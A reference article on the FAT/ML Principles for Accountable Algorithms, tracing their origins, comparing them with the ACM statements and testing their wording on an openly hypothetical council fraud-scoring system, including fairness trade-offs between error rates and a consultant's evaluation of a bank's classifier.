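# The FAT/ML Principles for Accountable Algorithms and the Precision of Transparency Standards

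## Where the FAT/ML principles came from and what "precision" means here

The FAT/ML principles are five short statements about how people who build decision-making software should answer for it to the public. They cover responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. Thirteen researchers wrote them in 2016. The name comes from Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), a workshop series that began in 2014, and the research community around it. The researchers also included a template for a Social Impact Statement, a public document in which a system's makers would explain how they meet each principle.

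The principles concern automated decision systems, software that takes in data about a case and either decides it or gives a human official a score or label that steers the decision. For example, an authority with more driving licence files than its staff can read uses software to sort them into probably genuine and probably fraudulent, then acts on the second group. In Boston, a man whose licence was wrongly flagged could not work until he had cleared the matter up. Nicholas Diakopoulos (2016), in *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, uses the case to show that designers make a value judgement about whom errors will hurt when they tune such software, because they can reduce false alarms only by letting more real frauds through.

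The law review article *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and co-authors, lists decisions that have passed from people to computers, including loan approvals, tax audits and visas. It argues that legislators and courts built their oversight tools for human decision-makers, and that these tools often fail on software. A clerk who makes a mistake has to answer to a superior, written rules and perhaps a court. The court can ask what the clerk intended, but it is much less clear how to judge the intent of a program. Diakopoulos adds that a democratic government is legitimate only so far as it answers to its citizens, while a company has no such mandate and acts mostly under social pressure or for commercial advantage.

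### From the workshops to the principles

A one-day workshop on worries of this kind took place on 12 December 2014 in Montreal, at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the main machine-learning conferences. Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas announced it in *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, responding to a White House review of "big data" from the same year, which had warned that data-driven decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it. The questions in the abstract on NeurIPS's site are mostly technical: how to remove bias without losing accuracy, how to build classifiers that people can interpret, and how to test whether an existing classifier complies with a policy. One participant, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, wrote in a 2014 post on her blog mathbabe, *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models*, that as far as she knew, nobody else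 was considering these questions when she took them up in 2011.

The principles came out of a different meeting, a seminar on "Data, Responsibly" held from 17 to 22 July 2016 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts week-long computer science seminars. It drew 39 participants, many of them from database research. The seminar report, *Data, Responsibly* (Abiteboul, Miklau and colleagues, 2016), includes a text headed "Principles for Accountable Algorithms" among the working groups' results. Diakopoulos and the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler signed the text and credited thirteen people, including themselves. All thirteen appear on the participant list in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Data, Responsibly* (2016), and the same thirteen signed the final version, *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*.

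Two of the thirteen authors worked at technology companies, Cong Yu at Google and Solon Barocas at Microsoft Research. The other eleven worked at universities, nine of them in the United States: Diakopoulos (Maryland), Friedler (Haverford), Christo Wilson (Northeastern), Suresh Venkatasubramanian (Utah), Arnaud Sahuguet (Cornell Tech), Kris Unsworth (Drexel), H. V. Jagadish (Michigan), Bill Howe (Washington) and Michael Hay (Colgate). Ben Zevenbergen was at Oxford and Marcelo Arenas at the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile. None listed a regulator or a civil rights group as an affiliation.

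The Dagstuhl version has seven principles. For the final text, the authors dropped privacy and human experimentation, saying that other documents covered them well, and renamed "Error and Uncertainty" as "Accuracy". They hardly changed the wording of the other principles. The Dagstuhl version also lacks the Social Impact Statement and the remark that some terms were left "purposefully under-specified", so both look like later additions. The final text is undated, but the five principles existed by 17 November 2016, when *How to Hold Algorithms Accountable* (Diakopoulos and Friedler, 2016) presented them in MIT Technology Review as the work of "the past several months".

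Diakopoulos had come to Dagstuhl with a list of his own already in print. In spring 2015 he had led a workshop at Columbia University where about 50 journalists and academics discussed what a news organisation might reveal about its algorithms. His 2016 article, in Communications of the ACM, sorts their ideas into five categories of information:

- Human involvement: what the algorithm is for, who controls it and who answers for it.
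- Data: how accurate, complete and up to date the data are, how people collected and labelled them, and whether any are private.
- The model: which features go in, how much weight each carries, and what assumptions lie behind them.
- Inferencing: error margins, the balance of false positives and false negatives, and how confident the system's outputs are.
- Algorithmic presence: whether an algorithm is at work at all, and what it has filtered out of view.

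The first four are fairly clearly related to FAT/ML principles. The last has no equivalent among them, although the man in Boston could hardly have challenged a classifier he didn't know existed. Diakopoulos thought publishing full source code was "overkill" in most cases. He preferred the model of car makers, who release crash-test results but not engineering drawings. He didn't expect anyone to volunteer damaging facts, so he looked to regulation or compulsory audits for those.

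The workshops grew into a conference. The first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, then abbreviated FAT\*, met at New York University on 23 and 24 February 2018, and its organisers presented it as building on FAT/ML. ACM FAccT lists Barocas as general chair and Friedler and Wilson as programme chairs, so three of the thirteen authors ran it. FAT/ML (2018) still called for papers for a fifth workshop, in Stockholm that July. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in 2019 and took its present name, ACM FAccT, immediately after the 2020 meeting.

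The community has studied fairness more than accountability. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, coded the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021 and found that 69% dealt with fairness, against 26% each for transparency and accountability. Most of the accountability papers proposed technical auditing tools or industry standards for self-governance, and the literature had little on regulation or enforcing compliance. The FAT/ML principles fit that pattern, since they were meant to help developers and product managers and carried no penalty for noncompliance.

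### The ACM statements of 2017 and 2022

On 12 January 2017, two months after the MIT Technology Review article, the ACM's US policy council (USACM) issued seven principles in its *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017): awareness, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing. ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) records that the council's European counterpart endorsed the principles and that the two bodies reissued them jointly on 25 May.

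The ACM statement clearly overlaps with the FAT/ML list, but nothing in the documents shows that one text produced the other. The ACM statement's only footnote cites a Federal Trade Commission report on big data. Diakopoulos sat on a panel about the statement that September, according to UnBias' *USACM panel on algorithmic transparency and accountability* (2017), but that is a link between people, and the panel took place after the statement was published. Both groups were working on the same problem in the same months, which is enough to explain the similarity.

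The descent of the ACM's 2022 statement from its 2017 one is documented. Jeanna Matthews co-authored the first and was a lead author of the second, and the announcement by her employer, Clarkson University, describes the new text as "building on" the old. *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022) raises the number of principles to nine. Security and privacy, maintainability, and environmental impact now have their own headings, and a new first principle, legitimacy and competency, concerns whether anyone should build the system at all. Projects with no clear scientific basis, such as inferring personality from a photograph of a face, do not satisfy this principle.

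The 2022 statement also allows less secrecy. In 2017 the council accepted that privacy, trade secrets or the risk of gaming could justify limiting access to "qualified and authorized individuals". Under the 2022 statement, these concerns can still limit access, but they cannot justify limiting scrutiny by third parties or excuse developers from acknowledging and repairing errors. The statement also calls for more transparency the greater a system's impact, with stricter demands in areas such as hiring, housing and credit.

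### Transparency, explainability, auditability, accountability

All these texts lean on four words that people often swap for one another. The licence case helps to keep them apart.

Transparency means that people outside the team that built a system can get information about it. An authority that publishes its error rates is transparent to that extent, though the figures may not help a driver who wants to know why the software flagged him. Explainability means giving him the reason in terms he can follow. Baeza-Yates and Matthews divide the idea further, using "interpretability" for information about the general procedure and "explainability" for information about a specific decision. They also warn against after-the-fact rationalisations that do not reflect how the system reached its result.

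Auditability means that outsiders can test the system, even without seeing its code. Diakopoulos proposed a law that would let anyone submit test data to a government agency and require the agency to run the data through its algorithm and return the results. A journalist could then submit two records that differ only in race and compare the results.

Accountability is the widest of the four, and much of the literature takes its definition from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify their conduct, and a forum, which may be a person, an organisation or the general public. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) breaks the relationship into stages: the actor informs the forum, the forum can question the actor, and the forum can pass judgement. An actor who does not comply may face consequences.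 *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, is stricter and counts a relationship as accountability only if it has an actor, a forum, standards, a process and consequences. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party beside developers and regulators, often with a court as arbiter.

An authority could publish every line of its code and still not be accountable if nobody had the standing to question it. Conversely, the ACM's 2017 principles hold an institution responsible for its algorithms' decisions even where it cannot feasibly explain them in detail. Disclosure supplies material that people can use to hold an institution to account. *Accountability Capture* (2025) makes a similar point that any form of record-keeping can support accountability if the records help someone give an account to a forum.

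By comparison, the FAT/ML definition of accountability is partial. It includes "an obligation to report, explain, or justify algorithmic decision-making" and to mitigate harm, so it covers the actor and the duty to give an account. It omits consequences, and it also omits a forum with the power to judge, unless the public that reads the Social Impact Statement counts as one.

### Precision of wording

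"Precision" here means how far a text's wording settles who must disclose what, to whom, and how anyone can tell whether it was done. It has nothing to do with metric precision, the statistical measure, which in the licence case would be the share of flagged licences that really are fraudulent. Four questions make the idea usable:

1. Who must act?
2. What must they do?
3. For whom?
4. What evidence would settle whether they did it?

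The questions were written for this reference, and none of the bodies discussed here adopted them as a test. The first three closely follow Bovens's actor, account and forum. They also resemble the analysis in *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (Otjacques, 2017), which treats a company report as a message from a sender to a receiver for a purpose. The fourth is included because a duty can be impossible to check even when its parties are named.

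The ACM's auditability principle shows what the questions pick up, because its drafters wrote it twice.

| Question | 2017 wording | 2022 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Nobody named | Managers |
| What must they do? | Record models, algorithms, data and decisions | Record the same things; auditing strategies also become public |
| For whom? | Nobody named | Individuals, public interest organisations and researchers, who may review the strategies |
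| What evidence would settle it? | Records that allow an audit | Records that allow an audit and let someone replicate the results |

The later wording is more precise in every row, particularly on replication, which an auditor can attempt and fail to achieve. But the 2022 statement does not specify who has to publish the auditing strategies or how long anyone must keep the records. Its greater precision also doesn't give it legal force. Both statements are recommendations, so a manager breaks no law simply by ignoring the later one.

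Transparency standards tend to be vaguest about who an explanation is for. "Principles for Accountable Algorithms" refers to explaining decisions to "end-users and other stakeholders". At the same Dagstuhl seminar, another working group, which included Howe and Sahuguet, listed eight audiences that might want an explanation: researchers, developers, consumers, policy makers, politicians, regulators, competitors and auditors. An explanation that satisfies a consumer will probably not satisfy an auditor, and a company may have good reasons for refusing to give a competitor one. The principles deliberately leave such matters open so that they can apply broadly, and they instruct readers to work out the meaning in each specific context.

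## The five principles and the Social Impact Statement

*Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* states each principle in a sentence or two. The Social Impact Statement then adds guiding questions and "initial steps" under each one, 14 questions and 20 steps in all. A statement should "minimally" answer the questions, while the steps are things a team can do, and write up, to reach an answer. Most of the instructions that an outsider could check are among the steps, so a company could skip the most demanding parts of the document and still meet the minimum.

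To test the wording, suppose that Eastmere, a fictional city council, buys software that scores housing benefit claims for likely fraud. Investigators open a case on every claim above a certain score, and the council stops the tenant's payments for six weeks while they look into it.

"Principles for Accountable Algorithms" calls for "algorithm creators" to produce the statement, so the same party must act under all five principles. In Eastmere it is unclear who that party is, because the vendor built the software but the council set the score at which payments stop. Each could reasonably expect the other to write the statement.

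### Responsibility

Under the first principle, makers must offer "externally visible avenues of redress" for harm to individuals or society, and create an internal role for someone responsible for fixing such problems promptly. The introduction to the list insists that a human is always ultimately responsible, and that "the algorithm did it" is no excuse. Diakopoulos and Friedler explained in their magazine article that they did not mean legal responsibility. They wanted somebody inside the organisation to have the authority to change the system, and the public to be able to reach that person. They thought a member of the technical team could do the job, given enough power and resources.

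The guiding questions cover who is responsible if the product harms users, how people report harm and seek a remedy, and who can order changes before and after launch. As first steps, the makers appoint the responsible person, publish contact details and plan for unintended consequences. They also write a "sunset plan" for managing the algorithm and its data once active development ends.

An outsider can check in a few minutes whether Eastmere has published a name and a working phone number, but not so easily whether the person who answers can switch the software off. "Timely" could also mean a week or a year. The guiding question on redress mistakenly refers to harm to "users". The users of Eastmere's software are its investigators, but the person who needs a remedy is the tenant. The principle itself is broad enough to include her, but a team that works only through the questions might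 forget her.

### Explainability

The second principle requires that makers can explain decisions, and the data behind them, to "end-users and other stakeholders" in non-technical terms. Diakopoulos and Friedler give the example of a risk score that a criminal court might see. A defendant and lawyer who understand the score can more easily challenge a mistake in it. Diakopoulos and Friedler also argue that meaningful explanations are possible for neural networks, although they grant that some models are easier to explain than others.

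The Statement's questions ask who the end-users and stakeholders are, how much of the system the makers can explain to them, and how much they can disclose about the data sources. The steps go further:

- plan how to explain decisions, in some cases with an automatic explanation for each one;
- let people see the data the organisation stores about them, and give them a way to change it;
- describe how, when and why somebody collected the training data, the past cases from which a machine-learning model derives its rules;
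- describe how the system collects or infers data about the person it is judging;
- disclose the sources of the data and explain how the team cleaned or transformed them;
- consider using a model that people can interpret directly.

The principle is weakly worded because "can be explained" describes an ability, so Eastmere would arguably comply if it could explain its scores but never did. A team can answer "none" to both "how much" questions, and it can "consider" an interpretable model without leaving anything for an outsider to inspect. The first question also lets makers choose their audience by deciding who counts as a stakeholder. The step on personal data is far more exact, because a tenant can ask to see the income figure on her file, submit a correction and find out whether anyone applied it.

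### Accuracy

The third principle, "Accuracy", has a misleading name, because it sets no level of accuracy. Makers have to identify, log and "articulate" the sources of error and uncertainty in the algorithm and its data, so that they can foresee the expected and worst-case consequences and reduce them. A system that is often wrong could satisfy this principle if its makers kept a thorough log. The Dagstuhl title, "Error and Uncertainty", described the content better. Diakopoulos and Friedler's article used "benchmarked" instead of "articulate", which is stricter because benchmarking involves comparing the errors with something.

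Makers answer four questions here: what the sources of error are and what they will do about them, how certain the system's decisions are, what the realistic worst cases are, and whether they have checked where the data came from and considered other sources. One of the steps is a sensitivity analysis, which measures how far uncertainty in the inputs carries over into the output. Eastmere's council should know, for example, whether a £10 mistake in a tenant's recorded weekly income could move her from the bottom of its list to the top. Other steps are to create a process for people to correct errors and to find a way to communicate the margin of error for each decision.

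The most precise instruction in the document is also here. Makers must take a random sample of their data, check it by hand early in development, before they use any information derived from it, and publish the overall error rate. This specifies what they must do, when, and for whom, and anyone can ask to see the published figure as evidence. Only the sample size is left unspecified, which matters because an error rate from a small sample is less reliable. If Eastmere checked 40 records and found one mistake, it could report an error rate of 2.5%, though the true rate might plausibly be anything from under 1% to about 13%. Twelve mistakes in 400 records would give a similar rate, 3%, but with a narrower range of roughly 2% to 5%.

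### Auditability

The fourth principle is the most specific about how to comply. It requires makers to let "interested third parties" probe, understand and review how the algorithm behaves, and it lists three ways to do this: detailed documentation, suitable application programming interfaces (APIs), and permissive terms of use. With an API, a researcher's program could send Eastmere's software thousands of made-up claims and record the scores.

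When the FAT/ML principles were written, researchers had reason to fear that breaking a website's terms of use could be a crime. Katyal (2026), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, first published in the UCLA Law Review in 2019, recounts a lawsuit by four researchers who wanted to test job and property sites for discrimination, using fake profiles and automatic data collection. The sites' terms did not allow this, and the researchers argued that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against computer misuse, exposed them to fines and prison. The FAT/ML principles ask makers to write terms that let the research community run automated public audits, which would have removed the problem for any company that followed this step.

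The remaining steps are to document the API and make it available, to release sample data, such as training data, where an audit requires them, and to plan how to communicate with outside auditors. An outsider can check most of this by querying the API and reading the terms of service.

The first guiding question, however, allows an alternative to public auditing. It asks whether the public can audit the system or whether sensitive information "would necessitate auditing by a designated 3rd party". The system's makers judge what is sensitive, and the document does not specify who appoints the auditor or whether the findings become public. Diakopoulos and Friedler accepted this compromise because they thought private audits, modeled on those in accounting, could give the public some assurance.

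The second guiding question is how to open the system to auditors without exposing it to manipulation. An interface that lets a researcher test thousands of invented claims could also show a fraudster which answers keep the score low. In *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Diakopoulos had argued that this fear is sometimes unfounded because people cannot game criteria they don't control. Sometimes gaming would even be welcome. If credit agencies published their scoring criteria, people could raise their scores only by handling money more responsibly. Neither point helps Eastmere much, because claimants supply many of the facts and can lie about them.

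### Fairness

Fairness prohibits an outcome, while the other four principles call for makers to provide, explain or record something. Algorithmic decisions must not create "discriminatory or unjust impacts" when compared across demographic groups, but the document does not explain how to make that comparison.

The questions are which groups the system may advantage or disadvantage, and what damage errors could do to different groups. The first of three steps is for makers to talk to people who know the "subtle social context" in which the system will operate. If they are building an automated decision-making tool, they should also use a "fairness-aware" algorithm, which takes some fairness measure into account. Finally, they should calculate the rate of each type of error, such as false positives and false negatives, for different sub-populations.

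Suppose Eastmere takes the third step and tests the software on 200 claims that its staff have already investigated, half from tenants under 30 and half from older tenants. Fraud is common in this sample because investigators had suspected these people.

| | Under 30 | 30 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | 100 | 100 |
| Fraudulent claims | 50 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 40 | 16 |
| False alarms | 10 | 4 |
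| Share of alarms that are right (metric precision) | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| Share of honest tenants flagged (false positive rate) | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |
| Share of frauds missed (false negative rate) | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 20 = 20% |

The vendor can truthfully tell the council that the software is fair, because four in five alarms are correct for tenants of any age. But a tenants' group can point out that an honest young tenant is four times as likely as an honest older one to lose six weeks of payments.

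A different classifier could equalise the false positive rates. Suppose it finds the same frauds but raises 5 false alarms among the younger tenants and 8 among the older ones. Then 10% of honest tenants in each group face an investigation, but the alarms are no longer equally accurate. For younger tenants, 40 of 45 alarms are right (89%), compared with 16 of 24 (67%) for older tenants.

This is a general result. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived it from one equation, which follows from simple counting. Let *p* be the share of a group that really is fraudulent, PPV the metric precision, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. The correct alarms make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct alarm there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones. Dividing the false alarms by the honest share of the group, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive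 rate:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ, except in extreme cases such as a classifier that produces no false positives. In Eastmere, *p* / (1 − *p*) is 1 for the younger tenants and 0.25 for the older ones, which explains the factor of four.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova found that both sides' figures were correct. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and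 39% for white ones, and when rates differ that much, equally reliable ratings must produce different error rates for the two groups.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about three conditions for scores that express a probability. The first is that scores should be accurate in each group, so that, for example, about 30% of the people who score 30% are actually positive. The second is that people who are actually positive should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who are actually negative should too. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or both groups have the same share of positives. They can hold approximately only if one of those two exceptions holds approximately. The theorem covers human decision-makers as well as software. Kleinberg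 and his co-authors expressly decline to recommend which condition to give up.

The error rates that the Social Impact Statement calls for are therefore useful to both sides of this argument, but they can't settle it. A reader who sees 20% beside 5% learns that an honest young tenant is four times as likely as an honest older one to be wrongly flagged. Chouldechova shows how to calculate the harm from such a gap when a high score leads to a penalty. With a six-week suspension, an honest young tenant loses 1.2 weeks of payments on average (20% of six weeks) and an honest older tenant loses 0.3. If an alarm led only to a phone call, the same gap would do much less harm. The council might still prefer equally reliable alarms, so that its investigators have no reason to treat a young tenant's case as weaker or stronger than an older tenant's.

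Readers can't calculate metric precision from the false positive and false negative rates without also knowing how common fraud is in each group. Publishing the raw counts, as in the table, would let them calculate every measure mentioned here, but the FAT/ML Principles for Accountable Algorithms call only for rates.

The article by Diakopoulos and Friedler comes closer to filling this gap than the principles do. It calls for makers to release and explain both the results of a fairness evaluation and "the criteria used". Under that wording, Eastmere would have to disclose that it had judged its software by the reliability of alarms. Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document* similarly treats the selection of a measure as an ethical choice that depends on the situation, and advises teams to document why they made it. The designer of the fairness-aware algorithm in the FAT/ML Statement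 also has to make a choice, by deciding which inequality to reduce.

Some critics think a better choice of measure would not address the real problem. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, so one has to examine the organisation that uses it. Eastmere partly supports this view, because the council's decision to stop payments before anyone has looked at the claim does more harm than the choice between two classifiers. Talking to people who know the local context, as the Statement advises, might reveal this in a way that a table of error rates would not.

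That advice lists eight aspects of identity to consider: race, sex, gender identity, ability status, socio-economic status, education level, religion and country of origin. Age is missing, although Eastmere's problem is about age. The list gives only examples, so a careful team could add age. Research on similar questionnaires suggests that people tend to notice what the form mentions. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023), 38 university students worked in small teams on one of three templates, from Microsoft, the US CIO Council and the Canadian government. They assessed an imaginary video chatbot and listed their top concerns before and after. Five students named stereotyping as a new concern, and all five had used the Microsoft template, which has a question about it. Several who had used the CIO Council's template worried about children, and only that template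 has a question about them.

The class was small, the session lasted 80 minutes and nobody tested the FAT/ML questions. Some students came away with concerns nobody had listed beforehand, such as job losses, so a template can broaden people's thinking too. Still, the pattern suggests that a team that treated the eight examples as a checklist could easily miss Eastmere's age gap.

### Reviews, publication and deliberate gaps

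"Principles for Accountable Algorithms" recommends that makers revisit the Social Impact Statement at least three times: at the design stage, before launch and after launch. Each review would have to examine different things. At the design stage, Eastmere can decide who will be responsible and which tenants are at risk, but it has no error rates because it has no model yet. Before launch, it can test the model on old cases. It has to wait until after launch to count complaints and see how the software handles ordinary claims.

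The FAT/ML Principles ask makers to publish the statement when the system launches, "so that the public has expectations for social impact". They do not ask makers to publish the design-stage draft, so readers can't see which plans changed before launch, or the post-launch revision, which would show whether the public's expectations were right. They also set no date for that revision. This is a weakness for software that keeps learning from new data, a difficulty Diakopoulos had raised in his 2016 article when he called for continual assessment.

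The Principles for Accountable Algorithms encourage makers to include privacy and human experimentation, which the five principles omit, in the overall assessment. Leaving both to other documents is sensible for a short text, but applying the principles repeatedly raises these subjects. A fraud detector's training data consist of people's benefit files, which Eastmere can hardly give to every researcher who asks. To calculate error rates by religion, Eastmere would have to record its tenants' religion.

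Gathering better evidence under the accuracy and fairness principles can involve human experimentation. Eastmere's figures cover only people whom somebody already suspected. To learn how much fraud the software misses among everyone else, the council would have to investigate a random sample of tenants with low scores, most of them honest. The five principles don't help a team decide whether it is acceptable to investigate people for the sake of a statistic.

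The FAT/ML Principles for Accountable Algorithms leave their terms "purposefully under-specified" on the grounds that the right meaning depends on context. This is a strong defence for fairness, given the incompatibility results. Equal false positive rates may be the right aim when an alarm stops someone's rent money, but they may be the wrong aim when an alarm brings help, such as extra support for people leaving prison, because then the people the system misses lose out.

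The defence is weaker for the other gaps. Context may explain why the FAT/ML Principles give no deadline for a "timely" remedy, but they could have asked each maker to set and publish one. The same goes for the size of the data sample. The Principles also refer only to "some of the terms above", so a reader can't tell which gaps are deliberate.

### A sample statement

A short statement for Eastmere's software might read as follows. All the details are invented.

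- Responsibility: The head of benefits answers for this software and can switch it off. Tenants can phone or write to her office, and a member of staff who did not work on the case will reply within five working days. When the council retires the software, the vendor will delete its copy of the data within 90 days.
- Explainability: Every letter that stops a payment lists the three facts that raised the score most, in plain English. Tenants can see these facts and correct them. The vendor trained the model on 8,000 investigations that the council closed between 2019 and 2023.
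- Accuracy: Staff compared 400 randomly chosen records with the original documents and found mistakes in 12, or 3%. In the worst realistic case, an honest tenant falls behind on the rent and loses her home. The council will lift the suspension at once for any tenant who receives an eviction notice.
- Auditability: Registered researchers can submit invented claims through a query interface and publish what they find. The training data contain private information, so a university team inspects them under contract and reports to the public once a year.
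- Fairness: In tests on 200 past investigations, the software wrongly flagged 20% of honest tenants under 30 and 5% of honest tenants aged 30 and over. It missed 20% of frauds in each group. Alarms were right 80% of the time in both groups. The council has chosen to keep alarms equally reliable and accepts the difference in false alarms that results.

The most informative parts of this statement are the council's own additions. The FAT/ML Principles do not call for a reply within five days, a letter listing three facts or an annual public report from the auditor. The last sentence under fairness is also optional. Without it, the entry would still contain everything the Principles call for about error rates, but readers would have to guess which measure the council had used to judge its software.

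Eastmere could also write a much worse statement that answered the same questions. Under fairness, it might write that errors "could affect some groups more than others" and that staff "will monitor this". That loosely answers both guiding questions but includes no figures.

### Reception and use

Early readers liked the document's practical side. Otjacques, whose 2017 paper on company reporting examined several sets of principles, thought the guiding questions set FAT/ML's list apart from similar ones. He called them a "good entry point" for companies that want to assess where they stand. Companies were disclosing very little at the time. Otjacques searched Alphabet's annual report for 2016 and found only positive statements about machine learning.

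Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, also reads the document favourably. She was looking for ways private companies could address algorithmic bias while American legislators did nothing, though she thought government intervention would be much more effective. She observes that many of the questions concern transparency, but thinks the document goes further by providing "important variables" for accuracy and auditability, such as sensitivity analysis, validity checks, error correction and audits by the public or a third party.

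Katyal then proposes a Human Impact Statement of her own. One of its six pre-launch criteria, identifying how uncertainty or statistical error affects different groups, comes from the FAT/ML text. Most of the others draw on work by the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Marc Roark. They require a company to look for less discriminatory alternatives, describe each in enough detail for reviewers to compare them, and explain why it prefers the one it chose. The FAT/ML principles ask makers to consider other data sources and more interpretable models, but not to set out rival designs and defend a choice between them. Katyal's criteria would therefore do more about the fairness gap, because Eastmere would have to compare its two classifiers and explain its choice.

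Katyal also wants the person responsible for compliance to be clearly separate from the programmers, whereas Diakopoulos and Friedler were content to give the role to someone on the technical team. Her arrangement seems safer for a tenant, who would otherwise complain about the software to one of the people who built it.

Katyal's reservations apply to impact assessments in general, not to the FAT/ML text in particular. A thorough assessment is expensive and slow. She also quotes the legal scholar Osagie Obasogie, who warned that without a commitment to normative principles an assessment can become "a mere procedural tool" that interests opposed to its purpose could capture. The FAT/ML Statement rests on stated principles, but the company writes it, chooses who audits the system and faces no penalty for a bland answer. To counter self-interested drafting, Katyal proposes protecting whistleblowers,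 since employees may know what their company has left out.

European data protection law requires an assessment before high-risk processing of personal data, but does not require the organisation to publish it. The FAT/ML Principles propose a Social Impact Statement that is public but voluntary. In its effects, the statement is closer to the racial impact statements that some American states prepare for criminal justice bills, which inform legislators without obliging them to change anything.

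No organisation appears to have published a Social Impact Statement based on the FAT/ML template. The OECD invites users of the tools in its online catalogue for trustworthy AI to describe their experience, but the entry for *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* lists no use cases. Other writers cite the template as a model. *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022), a guide for people who apply machine learning to cultural heritage collections, recommends it as one of three examples of algorithmic impact assessments.

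Some companies may have worked through the questions in private, and others may have published a statement online under another title. The FAT/ML Principles set up no register and named no recipient for the statements, so anyone who wants to know whether a company has written one has to ask it.

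## The principles applied to a bank's customer classifier and to a satirical system

The consultant Yiannis Kanellopoulos applied the FAT/ML principles to a working system, although he did not publish a Social Impact Statement. He founded Code4Thought, a Greek company that evaluates algorithms and the organisations that use them. *A Model for Evaluating Algorithmic Systems Accountability* (Kanellopoulos, 2018) notes that no widely accepted industry standard existed for such evaluations. He based a questionnaire on the FAT/ML principles and Diakopoulos's 2016 article, citing both, and tried it on a large financial institution that he does not name.

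### From principles to a questionnaire

The technical half of the model covers the algorithm under five headings. Four are Diakopoulos's categories: algorithmic presence, data, the model and inferencing. Kanellopoulos added "performance evaluation", which covers the measures a team chose to judge its algorithm, why it chose them and how it interprets the results. Under this heading, a council like Eastmere would have to tell him that it judged its fraud software by how reliable the alarms were. The Social Impact Statement does not cover this.

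Many of the technical questions are practical, such as how staff labeled the data, how they handle missing values, what they filter out, and whether they can trace an error to a person, the data or the algorithm.

The organisational half, which covers the institution, repeats the five FAT/ML principles almost word for word and adds Diakopoulos's remaining category, human involvement. Kanellopoulos took over most of the guiding questions from the Social Impact Statement but few of its "initial steps". For example, an institution has to describe its sources of error, but it doesn't have to check a random sample of its data by hand and publish the error rate. He asks institutions to "quantify" the damage that errors could do to different groups, a word the FAT/ML question doesn't use, but he names no measure. The most checkable FAT/ML instructions are among the steps, so omitting most of them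 makes the organisational half less exact than the FAT/ML document.

Kanellopoulos saw an advantage in the evaluation needing no access to the data. The institution's experts answer questions instead, which probably makes it easier for a secretive bank to agree. But the evaluator has to take many of their answers on trust, and the experts can't report faults they haven't noticed.

### What the evaluation found

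The bank wanted to sort users of its web and mobile platforms by digital literacy and give advanced functions to those who were digitally literate and basic functions to the rest.

Kanellopoulos concluded that the institution had full control over the quality and selection of its data but only partial control over the algorithm's design. The team had used clustering, which groups customers who behave alike, and association rules, which find habits that tend to occur together. He considered both easier to explain than a neural network.

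However, neither method defines digital literacy. Clustering might group customers who log in twice a month and only check their balance. They may be struggling with the app, or they may be programmers who have no other business with the bank. The team had no customers whose literacy a person had already judged, so it could not tell which. It also could not interpret the clusters and rules by human judgement. Kanellopoulos therefore found that the algorithm could not provide "reliable inferencing". He suggested semi-supervised learning, in which an expert labels a few examples and the algorithm uses them to help classify everyone else.

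Without labels, the bank had no error rate to disclose. It could have explained to a customer which habits put her in the basic group, but it would not have known whether she belonged there. A bank could follow the FAT/ML advice to consider an interpretable model, do well on explainability and still not know whether its classifier works.

The institution had no formal process for customers whom the algorithm harmed or frustrated, and nobody was responsible for making sure the algorithm worked as planned. Both organisational gaps fall under the FAT/ML responsibility principle and are easy to check.

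Kanellopoulos reports no finding about fairness. Older customers are an obvious group to check, but the bank couldn't have measured whether it wrongly gave the basic version to them more often than to others, again because it had no labels.

Kanellopoulos found the questions useful because they challenged the algorithm's creators about their choices, but he was judging his own model on a single case. He also gave no scale for terms such as "partial control", so a second evaluator might find very little control in the same answers. He acknowledged that his results were qualitative and wanted to find out whether accountability could be measured, especially for audits. His model also had nothing to compare its results with, a weakness he had criticized in the bank, and he planned to evaluate more companies to create a benchmark.

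### Later work by the same group

*Accountability of Algorithmic Systems: How We Can Control What We Can't Exactly Measure* (Kanellopoulos, 2019), his next article, refers to the difficulty of measurement in its subtitle. It presents the framework, which was still a set of questions for experts, to a business audience and recommends such an evaluation as a prerequisite for deploying a decision-making algorithm. O'Reilly advertised a talk for its data conference that year in which Kanellopoulos would describe using the framework at a "multibillion dollar high-tech corporation".

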